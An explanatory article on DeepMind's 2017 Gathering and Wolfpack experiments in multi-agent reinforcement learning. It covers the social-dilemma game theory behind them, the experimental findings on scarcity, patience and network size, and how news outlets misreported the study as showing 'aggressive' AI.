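# The Gathering game: scarcity and aggression among learning agents

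## The rules of the game and the dilemma it models

Gathering is a small computer game in which two artificial agents move around a grid and collect apples for points. Each has a beam that can knock the other out of play for a while. Each agent learns by trial and error which moves bring it more apples, without being programmed to share or fight, and the researchers track how often it fires the beam. Joel Leibo, Vinicius Zambaldi, Marc Lanctot, Janusz Marecki and Thore Graepel built the game at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and made it public in February 2017. They presented it that May in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* at AAMAS, an academic conference on autonomous agents.

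Social scientists have long asked when self-interested parties cooperate, and the game models that problem. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a blog post about the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) hoped that such simulations would help people understand and control systems like the economy, traffic and the ecology of the planet. In the conference paper, the DeepMind group had the narrower aim of describing "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule", whereas most earlier work on learning in games was about what an agent ought to do.

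### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Whatever the other does, a suspect serves one year less by testifying, but if both testify, each serves one year more than if both had stayed silent.

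According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and testifying "defecting", and they give the four possible payoffs letters. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues use these numbers, where higher is better and the row player's payoff comes first:

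| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So R is 3, P is 1, S is 0 and T is 4. A two-by-two game counts as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P. Both cooperating beats both defecting (3 against 1).
2. R > S. Both cooperating beats cooperating alone (3 against 0).
3. 2R > T + S. Two rounds of mutual cooperation beat one round as exploiter and one as victim (6 against 4).
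4. Either T > R, which the literature calls greed, or P > S, which it calls fear.

Without the condition 2R > T + S, the players could escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn them more than steady cooperation. It would then be unclear whether "cooperate" was the right name for the cooperative move.

Greed and fear here are only differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, explicitly sets aside any reference to thoughts or emotions, and the same caution suits a game whose players are small neural networks. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken has only greed, because a player does best by defecting against a cooperator but does better to cooperate with a defector. Stag Hunt has only fear, because a player who could count on the other to cooperate would have no reason to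 defect.

Leibo and colleagues took the four conditions from a 2002 article by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, who had simulated learning players in all three games. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated that model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008). Each player in it learns only one number, its probability of cooperating. If the last payoff beat a fixed aspiration level, the player becomes more likely to repeat its last action. Otherwise, it becomes less likely to repeat it.

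### From a single choice to a course of behaviour

The DeepMind group thought that modeling a dilemma as a single choice between two options left out too much. Real dilemmas unfold over time. Cooperation and defection describe policies, meaning agents' rules for choosing actions from what they observe, rather than single actions such as a step to the left. People can also cooperate more or less. They rarely decide at exactly the same moment, so one can often see what the other is starting to do and respond. Each of them sees only part of what is going on.

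The two-by-two game also leaves out how hard each option is to learn, and this matters more in the paper than any of these other problems. A player in that game defects simply by deciding to, but an agent in Gathering has to learn to find its rival, turn to face it and hit it twice. One option may be much harder to learn than the other, and no choice of values for R, P, S and T can express that.

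Leibo and colleagues admit that if their richer model led to the same conclusions as the two-by-two game, its realism would not justify the added complexity, and Occam's razor would favour the simpler model. They therefore looked for different conclusions by comparing Gathering with Wolfpack, a hunting game in the same paper.

Their replacement for the single choice is the sequential social dilemma. The definition starts from a Markov game, which is a game that moves through a series of states. At each step every player sees some part of the current state and picks an action. The state and the actions together determine the players' rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A player's long-run payoff is the expected total of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

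V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The researcher next defines two sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection, with no policy in both. Because behaviour comes in degrees, the researcher has to choose a measure, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

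Pairing one policy from each set with the other and with a copy of itself gives four long-run payoffs. Each player gets R when both follow the cooperating policy and P when both follow the defecting one. When they follow different policies, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. These payoffs form an empirical payoff matrix, a two-by-two table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting states, the four payoffs meet the same four conditions.

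*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the dilemma as "not assumed but measured". Whether the game qualifies as a dilemma therefore depends on which policies go into the two sets. If the policies in the defecting set aim poorly, T may fall below R, and the same grid with the same apples may no longer qualify.

Later papers have kept the definition, with adjustments. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, require both greed and fear. They also replace the two sets with a sliding scale, made by mixing a cooperative policy and a defecting one in different proportions. The scale only ranks policies, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3 but not twice as cooperative. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the definition to any number of players.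 Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, keep the original four conditions but apply them to each agent separately, so that the agents can have unequal payoffs. In their example, one prisoner serves five extra years for an earlier conviction whatever happens, but both prisoners still face a dilemma.

### The rules of Gathering

An agent that moves onto an apple gets a reward of 1, and the apple disappears. It comes back after a set number of frames, called the apple respawn time (N_apple in the paper). A longer respawn time means scarcer apples.

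The beam travels in a straight line in the direction the agent is facing. Two hits "tag" the other agent, which then leaves play for the removal time, N_tagged frames. Tagging doesn't change either agent's points, so the agent that fires gains only a period alone with the apples.

At each step an agent chooses one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right; turn left or right; fire the beam; or stand still. Its view reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. It sees this area as a coloured image of 16 by 21 squares, in which it always appears blue and its opponent red. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

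The experimenters vary N_apple and N_tagged and keep the other rules fixed. They call the removal time "conflict-cost", which is slightly misleading because a long removal harms the tagged agent but benefits the agent that tagged it.

The beam-use rate measures aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both agents are in play. Misses count as much as hits. The researchers treat the rate as a proxy for the tendency to defect.

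These rules could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear requires P to be better than S, and Leibo and colleagues explain that it usually is because two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets none. Both agents would still do better if neither fired, because aiming and firing take time they could spend picking apples.

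Researchers still use the game in much the same form. *Beyond Scalar Rewards (2026)* describes a version in which each apple is worth one point, two hits remove a rival, and both timers last 25 steps. The grid is 38 by 16 squares, with about 120 places where apples grow.

### The learners

Each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each action. The method dates from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning (2013)*, which applied it to single-player video games. The networks in Gathering are tiny: two hidden layers of 32 units each, then eight outputs, one per action. After every action the agent has a record of what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. Training nudges the estimates towards agreement with such records by the rule

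Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the current estimated value of taking action a in situation s. The term in brackets is the error in that estimate, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, minus the network's prediction. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

The rule shows how an agent can learn to attack even though attacking earns no reward. The estimate for firing can rise only if firing tends to lead to situations with higher estimates, such as a field of apples and no rival. The value of the apples must spread back, one step at a time, to the shots that made them available. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so an apple 25 steps away counts for about 78 per cent of an immediate one.

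At the start of training the agents act entirely at random. The share of random actions then falls steadily to one in ten, and otherwise each agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Since the beam is one of eight actions, about one step in eighty is still a random shot after that decline. Each agent stores its 100,000 most recent steps, or roughly a hundred episodes, and trains on samples of them.

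The agents have no memory, since each network's only input is the current frame. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* explains that Atari-playing networks usually receive the last four frames together, which gives them a short-term memory and lets them work out how things are moving. When the rival is missing from its view, a Gathering agent has no direct way to tell whether the rival has been tagged or has wandered off. Nor can it base its behaviour on how the rival acted a hundred steps ago, so strategies like "cooperate until the other attacks, then retaliate" are largely out of reach. Such strategies are central to theories of how cooperation survives when people meet repeatedly.

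Each agent also treats the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other is learning. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is exactly right only when the other agent's policy is fixed. While both are learning, each faces an environment that keeps changing, and the usual single-agent theory no longer applies. The DeepMind group called this "a feature, not a bug" for work that aims to describe behaviour, because real social environments change in the same way.

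The blog post compares the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The paper's description fits these networks much better. It calls the agents' independence a form of bounded rationality and says the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", without conscious deliberation.

### When tagging pays

Simple arithmetic shows when the beam is worth using. The numbers here are invented for this illustration. Suppose there are ten apple cells, an agent can pick one apple every two frames, and landing two hits takes six frames in which the attacker picks nothing. Suppose also that the agents pick each apple as soon as their speed allows and split the apples evenly while both are in play.

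With N_apple at 20, the ten cells yield one apple every two frames. Two agents sharing them get 0.25 apples per frame each, while an agent on its own gets 0.5. If N_tagged is 25, tagging the rival brings an extra 0.25 apples per frame for 25 frames, or 6.25 apples. The six frames of shooting cost 1.5. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| N_apple | N_tagged | Apples per frame, sharing | Apples per frame, alone | Gain from tagging | Cost of tagging | Net |
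|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.5 | +4.75 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.15 | +0.475 |

When apples return after 5 frames, there are more apples than two agents can pick. An attacker gains nothing by removing its rival, because it has no time to collect the extra apples, and it loses the three it could have picked instead of tagging. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for why agents are peaceful when apples are very plentiful. Tagging also leaves the attacker worse off when the removal time is short, because the rival returns before the attacker has made up for the apples it missed.

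In the same illustration, a single agent can just keep up with all ten cells when N_apple is 20, so a one-sided attack moves apples from one agent to the other without wasting any. The collective loss comes when both agents spend the same six frames shooting, because neither picks any apples and the pair loses about three.

In the bottom row, apples are ten times scarcer than in the top row, but tagging gains the attacker only about half an apple. With N_tagged at 25, tagging starts to benefit the attacker when N_apple passes about 12. The benefit peaks at 20 and then shrinks, since a monopoly on very few apples isn't worth much. This arithmetic explains why agents are peaceful when apples are plentiful, but it doesn't predict that aggression will keep rising as apples get scarcer. If it does keep rising, part of the reason may be that agents give up less by shooting. With N_apple at 200,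 an agent that shoots for six frames forgoes 0.15 of an apple, and one with nothing to pick forgoes almost nothing.

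## What the 2017 experiments found

The main experiment varied the apple respawn time and the removal time. For each combination, the DeepMind group trained a separate pair of agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, and measured how often they fired the beam.

### Scarcity and removal time

Agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal was long, and less often where apples were plentiful or removal was short. The differences between settings showed up early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed the beam-use rate, it almost always raised it. (Presumably this leaves out the very start, when an agent picking actions at random fires on one step in eight and a peaceful one can only come down from there.)

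The group published these results as plots and videos rather than tables of rates, so a reader can see whether aggression rose or fell but can't get a reliable figure for how much. Readers have to check the plot for mixed settings, such as scarce apples with a short removal time, because these fit both halves of the verbal summary.

Each pair of agents trained at only one level of scarcity, and the experiment compared pairs trained in different conditions. When Leibo and colleagues write in their blog post that agents learn to tag "as the number of apples is reduced", they are describing this comparison, not one pair whose food ran out during training. The experiment didn't test whether, or how soon, agents from a rich environment would start tagging each other after a sudden shortage.

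A longer removal encourages shooting because it makes attacking more profitable and makes it worse to be the agent that doesn't shoot. The group's term "conflict-cost" makes this result sound irrational because it doesn't specify that the victim bears the loss.

The beam-use rate counts misses, so an agent with poor aim can appear more aggressive than one with good aim. The rate also can't distinguish an agent that has learned to remove its rival from one that fires because it loses little by doing so. This limitation matters most where apples are scarce and an agent often has nothing to pick.

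### What kind of dilemma the agents faced

To test whether Gathering was a social dilemma at a given setting, the group played cooperating and defecting policies against each other. They took the cooperators from environments with plentiful apples and short removal, where agents had learned to shoot little. The defectors came from environments with scarce apples and long removal. The group drew policies from the two sets, had them play an episode at the setting under test, and entered the scores in the matching cells of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled, which gave estimates of R, P, S and T for that setting.

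Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Some settings were not social dilemmas, either because two cooperators did no better than two defectors or because the payoffs gave agents no reason to defect out of greed or fear.

An extension of the earlier worked example shows how the timers can produce these different results. With the same invented numbers, suppose an attacker shoots its rival again as soon as the rival returns, so that play runs in cycles of six frames of shooting followed by the removal. A victim that never fires back can pick apples only during those six frames. If both agents shoot, neither picks anything for six frames, and they take turns having the removal period to themselves. The average number of apples per agent per cycle is then:

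| N_apple | N_tagged | R | P | S | T | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10.3 | 6.25 | 3 | 12.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 25 | 15.5 | 6.25 | 3 | 12.5 | Stag Hunt |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 2.5 | No dilemma |

When apples take 15 frames to return (N_apple) and a tagged agent is removed for 25 frames (N_tagged), attacking a peaceful rival yields more than leaving it alone (12.5 against 10.3), and shooting back at an aggressive rival yields more than not shooting back (6.25 against 3). When apples return after 5 frames, attacking a peaceful rival yields fewer apples than leaving it alone, but an agent under constant attack still does better by fighting back. If the removal is also very short, even fighting back is no longer worthwhile, and the dilemma disappears.

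Taking cooperators and defectors from different environments is a problem because the two may differ in more than aggression. An agent trained among plentiful apples with a peaceful rival has had little practice at dodging a beam or finding scarce apples. When it does badly against a defector in a harsh environment, some of the loss may come from inexperience rather than from not shooting. That would lower S and make the fear in the game look larger than it is.

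Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training both kinds of policy in one environment, with apples returning after 40 frames and a removal time of 20. They changed the agents' rewards instead:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + a · rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is the other agent's, and a is the weight the agent gives to the other's apples. They set a to 0 for the defecting policies and 0.5 for the cooperative ones. They used a different learning method, actor-critic, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. The payoffs still fitted a Prisoner's Dilemma: an agent gained by cooperating less with a given partner, but the pair lost when both did so. This is decent evidence that the dilemma doesn't result from how the DeepMind group picked its policies, though they tested only one setting of the timers.

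### Patience, experience and network size

The DeepMind group next varied the learners' discount factor, the size of their store of past experience, and the size of their network, and plotted aggression against scarcity for each version.

Agents with a higher discount factor, which value later rewards more, shot more. The group suggests this is probably because tagging brings a benefit only later, through the apples an agent collects while its rival is away. In the worked example, with N_apple at 20 and N_tagged at 25, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up apples worth about 1.5 while it shoots and gains about 5.2 afterwards, with both amounts discounted to the moment it starts shooting. At 0.9, the loss and the gain are almost equal at about 1.2, and at 0.8 the agent loses 0.9 and gains 0.3. When apples were very plentiful, even the patient agents in the experiment didn't learn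 to attack, because attacking brought no later gain.

This looks like the reverse of a standard result about repeated games, in which patience makes cooperation possible. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. One that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 1/2, below which the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. More generally, the paper proves that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than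 the minimum the other could force on them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that patient players will cooperate, since permanent defection remains an equilibrium. It also assumes that players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, which the Gathering agents can hardly do because they have no memory. Patience mostly makes these agents give more weight to the apples they can collect after a successful attack.

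The learning rule doesn't explain the difference. In simpler games where players choose directly between cooperating and defecting, patience helped cooperation among agents using Q-learning, the method behind the Gathering agents' deep Q-networks. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) reports that cooperation dominated mostly when learners combined a small learning rate with a large discount factor. A later study with the same main title, *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), placed learners on a lattice and varied how many neighbours each one considered. Cooperation fell as the discount factor fell, and was negligible at 0.7 or below regardless of the number of neighbours.

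A larger store of past experience made Gathering agents less aggressive, the opposite of the effect of patience. The DeepMind group attributes this to the larger store giving each agent more examples of how its rival behaves, which improves its dodging more than its aim. Shooting at a rival that dodges well is less rewarding, so agents learn to shoot less.

That explanation is plausible, but a larger store also contains older records. Wang and colleagues point out that when both agents are learning, old records may no longer match how the other agent behaves, and can then hold learning back. A Gathering agent with a large store might shoot less because it is learning from records of a rival that has since changed. The beam-use rate would fall under either explanation, but counting how many shots hit would help tell them apart.

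Leibo and colleagues report that larger networks made the agents more aggressive at every level of scarcity they tried. They argue that a larger network can more easily learn to aim, whereas an agent of any size can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival. On this account, agents with smaller networks attacked less because they were worse at it, not because they were more inclined to share.

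### Wolfpack and the reversal

That explanation would be hard to assess from Gathering alone, so the second game, Wolfpack, is important. In Wolfpack, two learning agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within it. The rationale is that two wolves can guard a carcass that a lone wolf may lose to scavengers.

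The researchers varied the capture radius and the bonus for catching the prey together. They measured cooperation as the average number of wolves close enough to share each capture. Changing these settings affected how much the wolves cooperated, which they did in two ways. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before catching it.

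To build the payoff matrices, the group took cooperators from environments with a large radius and bonus and defectors from environments where both were small. The resulting games included Prisoner's Dilemmas, as in Gathering, along with Chicken and Stag Hunt.

Changing the size of the network had opposite effects in the two games:

| | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating** | collecting apples without shooting | catching the prey together |
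| **Defecting** | tagging the rival | catching the prey alone |
| **Harder to learn** | defecting, because the agent must aim | cooperating, because the wolves must coordinate |
| **Effect of a larger network** | more defection | less defection |

A lone wolf only has to reach the prey, but a wolf hunting with a partner must also account for where its partner is. A larger network makes this easier to learn. In both games, agents with larger networks did more of the behavior that was harder to learn.

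This is the strongest result in the paper, and it answers the group's own worry about Occam's razor. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, so a model made up only of R, P, S and T doesn't distinguish between them, and gives no reason to expect a larger network to defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The group therefore suggested that anyone modelling a real dilemma should consider which behaviour is easier to learn, as well as what each outcome is worth. Cooperation is the default in situations that resemble Gathering, and defection is the default in those that resemble Wolfpack.

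The result doesn't prove that difficulty is the cause, since the games differ in many other ways. For example, one wolf's catch can reward the other, whereas an apple always goes to one agent. A more direct test would make the beam aim itself and leave the rest of Gathering unchanged. If difficulty is the cause, most of the extra aggression seen in larger networks should then disappear.

The other two changes to the learners each affected defection in the same direction in both games. A larger store of experience reduced defection in Wolfpack too, where the group thought it gave the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate. More patient wolves hunted alone more often, which is odd because a wolf that waits for its partner gives up a small reward now for a larger one later, so patience ought to encourage cooperation. The group's explanation for the effect of patience, that tagging brings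 a reward only later, applies to Gathering but doesn't explain the Wolfpack result.

### How far the results extend

All of these results come from games between two agents that learned by one method with very small networks. Scarcity might produce much less aggression in a larger group. With two agents, an attacker gets all the apples its rival would have taken. With ten agents sharing equally, removing one frees a tenth of the apples, and the attacker gets only a ninth of those despite doing all the shooting.

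No independent group appears to have rerun the sweep over both timers, perhaps partly because of a lack of public code. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Ji, Qin and Lei, three students at ETH Zürich, said they believed their versions of Gathering and Wolfpack were the first to be publicly available, six years after the original paper. The scarcity result is intuitive, and the worked example suggests why it should hold over at least part of the range, but the evidence for its exact shape still comes from the original experiment.

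The students' Gathering differs from DeepMind's in several ways. One hit removes an agent, there are at most three apples at a time, and an agent loses 0.05 points whenever it gets nothing. An apple comes back after three frames in a random place. The students wanted to know whether extra rewards from a central planner could make agents cooperate, so they used a single setting and measured cooperation by how much of the time each agent stayed in play. The extra rewards did not make the agents cooperate. The students also gave their agents memory, because networks without it failed to learn an effective policy. DeepMind's agents did not need memory, so results from one version may not carry over to the other.

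Some later work uses the name "Gathering" for a different game. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and agents that pick too many can stop regrowth. Scarcity there depends partly on what the agents do, whereas in the 2017 game the experimenters set the respawn time. The 2021 version also needed a correction to the beam, because two agents could remove each other in the same step. Simultaneous removal affects P, the payoff for mutual aggression, because neither agent gets the time alone with the apples that usually keeps P above S in the original game.

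## How the press and early critics read the result

DeepMind's blog post about Gathering is now dated 2 February 2017, but the public seems to have first seen it a week later. The earliest reports date from Thursday 9 February. TechCentral's *Will robots kill us?* (2017), a Bloomberg story that the South African site republished that day, says the paper went online on Thursday. The Verge's *Google's DeepMind pits AI against AI to see if they fight* (2017) describes the study as "published today".

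The Bloomberg story opens with a line about robot overlords, then gives a good account of both games, including why larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Joel Leibo, the paper's lead author, told its reporter by email that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment. According to TechCentral, he also said that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intent. He thought it would be interesting to give future agents "the ability to reason about other agent's beliefs and goals".

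The remark about memory contradicts much of what other outlets later wrote. An agent that sees only the current frame can't hold a grudge or keep count of who has picked more apples.

### From Bloomberg to the *Daily Express*

Most of the early reports were decent. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017), Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* and The Verge's report gave the two games equal weight. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful* is better than its headline suggests. It credits Bloomberg, covers both games and concedes that the findings "might seem obvious", but it leaves out what Leibo said about memory.

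Wired UK also quoted Leibo, and other outlets copied those quotations for more than a year. At least two of the quoted sentences also appear in the paper, which Leibo and his co-authors wrote for specialists. One of them links less aggressive policies to abundant environments "with less possibility for costly action". "Costly" there refers to the time a tagged agent spends out of play. In *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'*, IBTimes UK interpreted the cost as the possibility of not getting a reward.

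The tone of the coverage changed over the weekend. In *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, published in *Fortune* on Sunday 12 February, Morris (2017) wrote that smart robots have no inherent hesitation to harm one another, or presumably any human in their way. On Monday the *Daily Express*, a British tabloid, published Sean Martin's *Google's DeepMind becomes 'highly aggressive' when stressed warns search giant*. Martin (2017) began with predictions of humanity's downfall and wrote that DeepMind chose aggressive strategies "when it is in fear of losing".

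By Tuesday the popular-science site ScienceAlert had published a similar story. In the version now online, DeepMind turns "highly aggressive" when it "feels like it's about to lose". The wording is so close to Martin's that one probably drew on the other, or both drew on a third report.

Jed Hartman (2017), in *News distortion example*, a blog post from the same Monday, used the *Express* article to show how news gets distorted. He pointed out that DeepMind's own post was factual and that the *Express* had left out Wolfpack, the second game. The omission was unusual, since ScienceAlert, IBTimes UK and HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* all described Wolfpack and said that its agents learned to cooperate. These articles' mistakes were mostly about Gathering.

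Specialists made less fuss. Jack Clark joked in issue 29 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that DeepMind had been spying on his Sunday habit of paralysing a friend in an orchard. He added that such research could be very useful for large simulations with many agents.

### Stress and the fear of losing

The phrase "highly aggressive" in the *Express* came from the DeepMind group's paper, which used it for policies that fire the beam a lot. Journalists added the references to stress and fear.

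Nothing in a Gathering agent corresponds to stress, since its network only estimates how much reward each action will bring. The game also has no loser, because an agent is rewarded for the apples it picks and not for finishing ahead of its rival. An agent couldn't tell that it was behind, since the image it sees shows no score.

Psychologists have linked people's cooperation to trust, mood, concern for the future and regard for others. The DeepMind group writes that its simple learners have no internal variables that directly correspond to these. The group also mentions in passing that negative emotions promote cooperation in people. There is no reason to expect this to carry over to the agents, but if it did, a stressed agent would shoot less.

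Some of the confusion probably came from the group's vocabulary. IBTimes UK quoted the paper's sentences about "greed" and "fear" without explaining that both words refer to payoffs. A reader who sees "the fear motivation" in a news story will naturally think that something is afraid.

In *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (15 February 2017), Ken Payne, who writes about military strategy, argued that the agents didn't fight or cooperate for the reasons people do. In his view, human cooperation grew out of war between groups. When many fighters can concentrate their attacks on a few, the larger side's advantage grows faster than its numbers, so groups that held together beat those that didn't. Over roughly half a million years, this pressure favoured empathy and the ability to guess what others believe. DeepMind's agents, acting in what Payne called a "toy universe", had no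 such history.

That seems right, although Payne slightly overstated the agents' cooperation when he wrote that they "cooperated happily" while apples were plentiful, since they only left each other alone. He also wrote that picking a digital apple takes less cooperation than a mammoth hunt, but didn't mention that the same paper included a hunting game. He still thought that groups of AI systems would face scarce resources and possibly conflict over them, and that their inclination to cooperate might differ radically from ours.

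### Apples that ran out

The peaceful agents and the aggressive ones were different pairs, each trained at one fixed respawn time. Engadget instead described a single pair that was "quite peaceful at the start" and became aggressive as the fruit ran low. The Verge wrote that zapping increased "when stocks dwindled", and ScienceAlert and TechRadar's *Google's latest AI tests show computers are just as selfish as humans* gave much the same account.

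The journalists' mistake was partly understandable, because Leibo and colleagues' blog post described the comparison as though apples were being taken away while the agents learned. Bloomberg avoided the mistake by explaining that the researchers could vary how often apples appeared, and that agents learned to attack when apples were scarce.

The researchers found that agents trained for a long time with scarce apples develop a habit of shooting. In Engadget's version, agents that have been getting along turn on each other as soon as food runs short, which would suggest that any cooperative system might do the same during a temporary shortage.

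Engadget's description could still be true within a single game. A trained agent chooses its action based on what it can see, so it may well fire more when few apples are in view, and DeepMind's video might have given that impression. DeepMind plotted average firing rates, which don't show whether an agent fires more when it sees fewer apples.

### Cleverer and more aggressive

According to ScienceAlert, sabotage and greed appeared only when Google tested "more and more complex forms of DeepMind". HuffPost UK wrote that agents became more aggressive as their networks became more sophisticated. Both articles then described Wolfpack, but neither mentioned that larger networks made the wolves more cooperative.

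The group plotted results for just two network sizes, neither of them large. The standard agent has roughly 34,000 adjustable weights if every colour value in the image feeds into the first layer. Several reports called the bigger version "more intelligent", which suggests a range of abilities that neither network had.

In the Gathering graph in DeepMind's blog post, agents with either network fired more as apples became scarcer, and those with the larger network fired more at every level of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues wrote that agents with more capacity tagged more often "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". That sentence compares the two networks at each level of scarcity, and doesn't mean that agents with the larger one ignored scarcity. The Verge, however, concluded that the cleverer AI had "decided it was better to be aggressive in all situations", and Engadget wrote that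 firing went up regardless of how many apples were left. Both outlets did go on to give the group's explanation, that aiming is hard to learn.

Morris based his warning about robots and humans on the same sentence. Nothing in the agents' reward discouraged them from tagging each other, but the researchers had chosen that reward, so the absence of hesitation was a design decision, not a finding. The game also included no humans and nothing that represented them.

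His other criticism is stronger. He wrote that real people aren't consistently rational, which casts doubt on the hope expressed in the blog post that agents resembling *homo economicus* could help people understand the economy and traffic. The objection applies less to the paper, which doesn't present the agents as perfectly rational.

### The system that beat the Go champions

Martin wrote that Google's AI program, "known as DeepMind", had beaten the world champion at Go and was now continuing "its ruthless streak". TechRadar also treated DeepMind as a program famous for Go. ScienceAlert described a single system that mastered Go, then learned to mimic a human voice, then turned on its rivals over apples.

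DeepMind is a company, and its Go program, AlphaGo, was a different system from the Gathering agents. AlphaGo combined deep neural networks with a search through possible future moves, while a Gathering agent has one tiny network and doesn't search ahead. The projects did share some people, including Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper on AlphaGo. Confusing the two systems probably did more than the other mistakes to make the story frightening, because learning to shoot in a grid game seems more threatening in a machine that has just beaten the best human Go players than in a small network.

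The Washington Times (2018) retold the February story in October of the following year, with the same quotations from Wired. A later article by IFLScience tried to correct the reports of an AI that "feels it's about to lose", and explained that the study was about cooperation. But it also wrongly said that DeepMind had copied one AI and put the copies on opposing teams. Each agent had its own network and learned separately.

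### Was the result obvious?

Other critics saw nothing notable in the result. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. He argued that it is no surprise that an AI fires lasers in a game that allows it, because nobody has given the AI a conscience or a rule against doing so.

This objection doesn't address the group's question, which was when agents learn to attack. Every agent had the beam, but those trained where apples were plentiful used it much less, so the presence of a weapon doesn't explain the difference. Loukides's advice not to give AIs guns would work in Gathering but not in Wolfpack, where a wolf defects just by catching the prey without its partner. He also guessed that humans would be quicker to shoot than the agents, out of reflex, fear or fun, but the experiments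 had no human players to test this.

A sharper criticism, *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, had appeared on 10 February on the blog of REINS, a project on responsible intelligent systems at Utrecht University. The DeepMind group seemed surprised that more complex strategies led to more cooperation in one game and less in the other, and the blogger was "surprised that they are surprised". The blogger argued that the result obviously depends on the game, that anyone who looks at these two can see why agents cooperate less in one than in the other, and that more sophisticated strategies only make the difference clearer. The blogger had once done the same experiment with a master's student. The post also warned readers not to credit the agents with compassion or morality, since all they do is optimise a function.

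The post also swaps the two results, wrongly reporting that greater complexity produces more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This may be only a slip, but it is awkward in a post arguing that the answer is obvious.

The critics have a point about scarcity, and DeepMind's own blog post introduces the agents' peaceful behavior when apples are plentiful with the words "rather naturally". The group's case for novelty rests on network size, which had opposite effects in two games that look the same when modeled with four payoffs. "It all depends on the game" is true, and REINS may well have seen the answer by looking at the rules. But most of the theory in this field described a game by its payoffs, and the payoffs in these two games were not enough to predict the difference.

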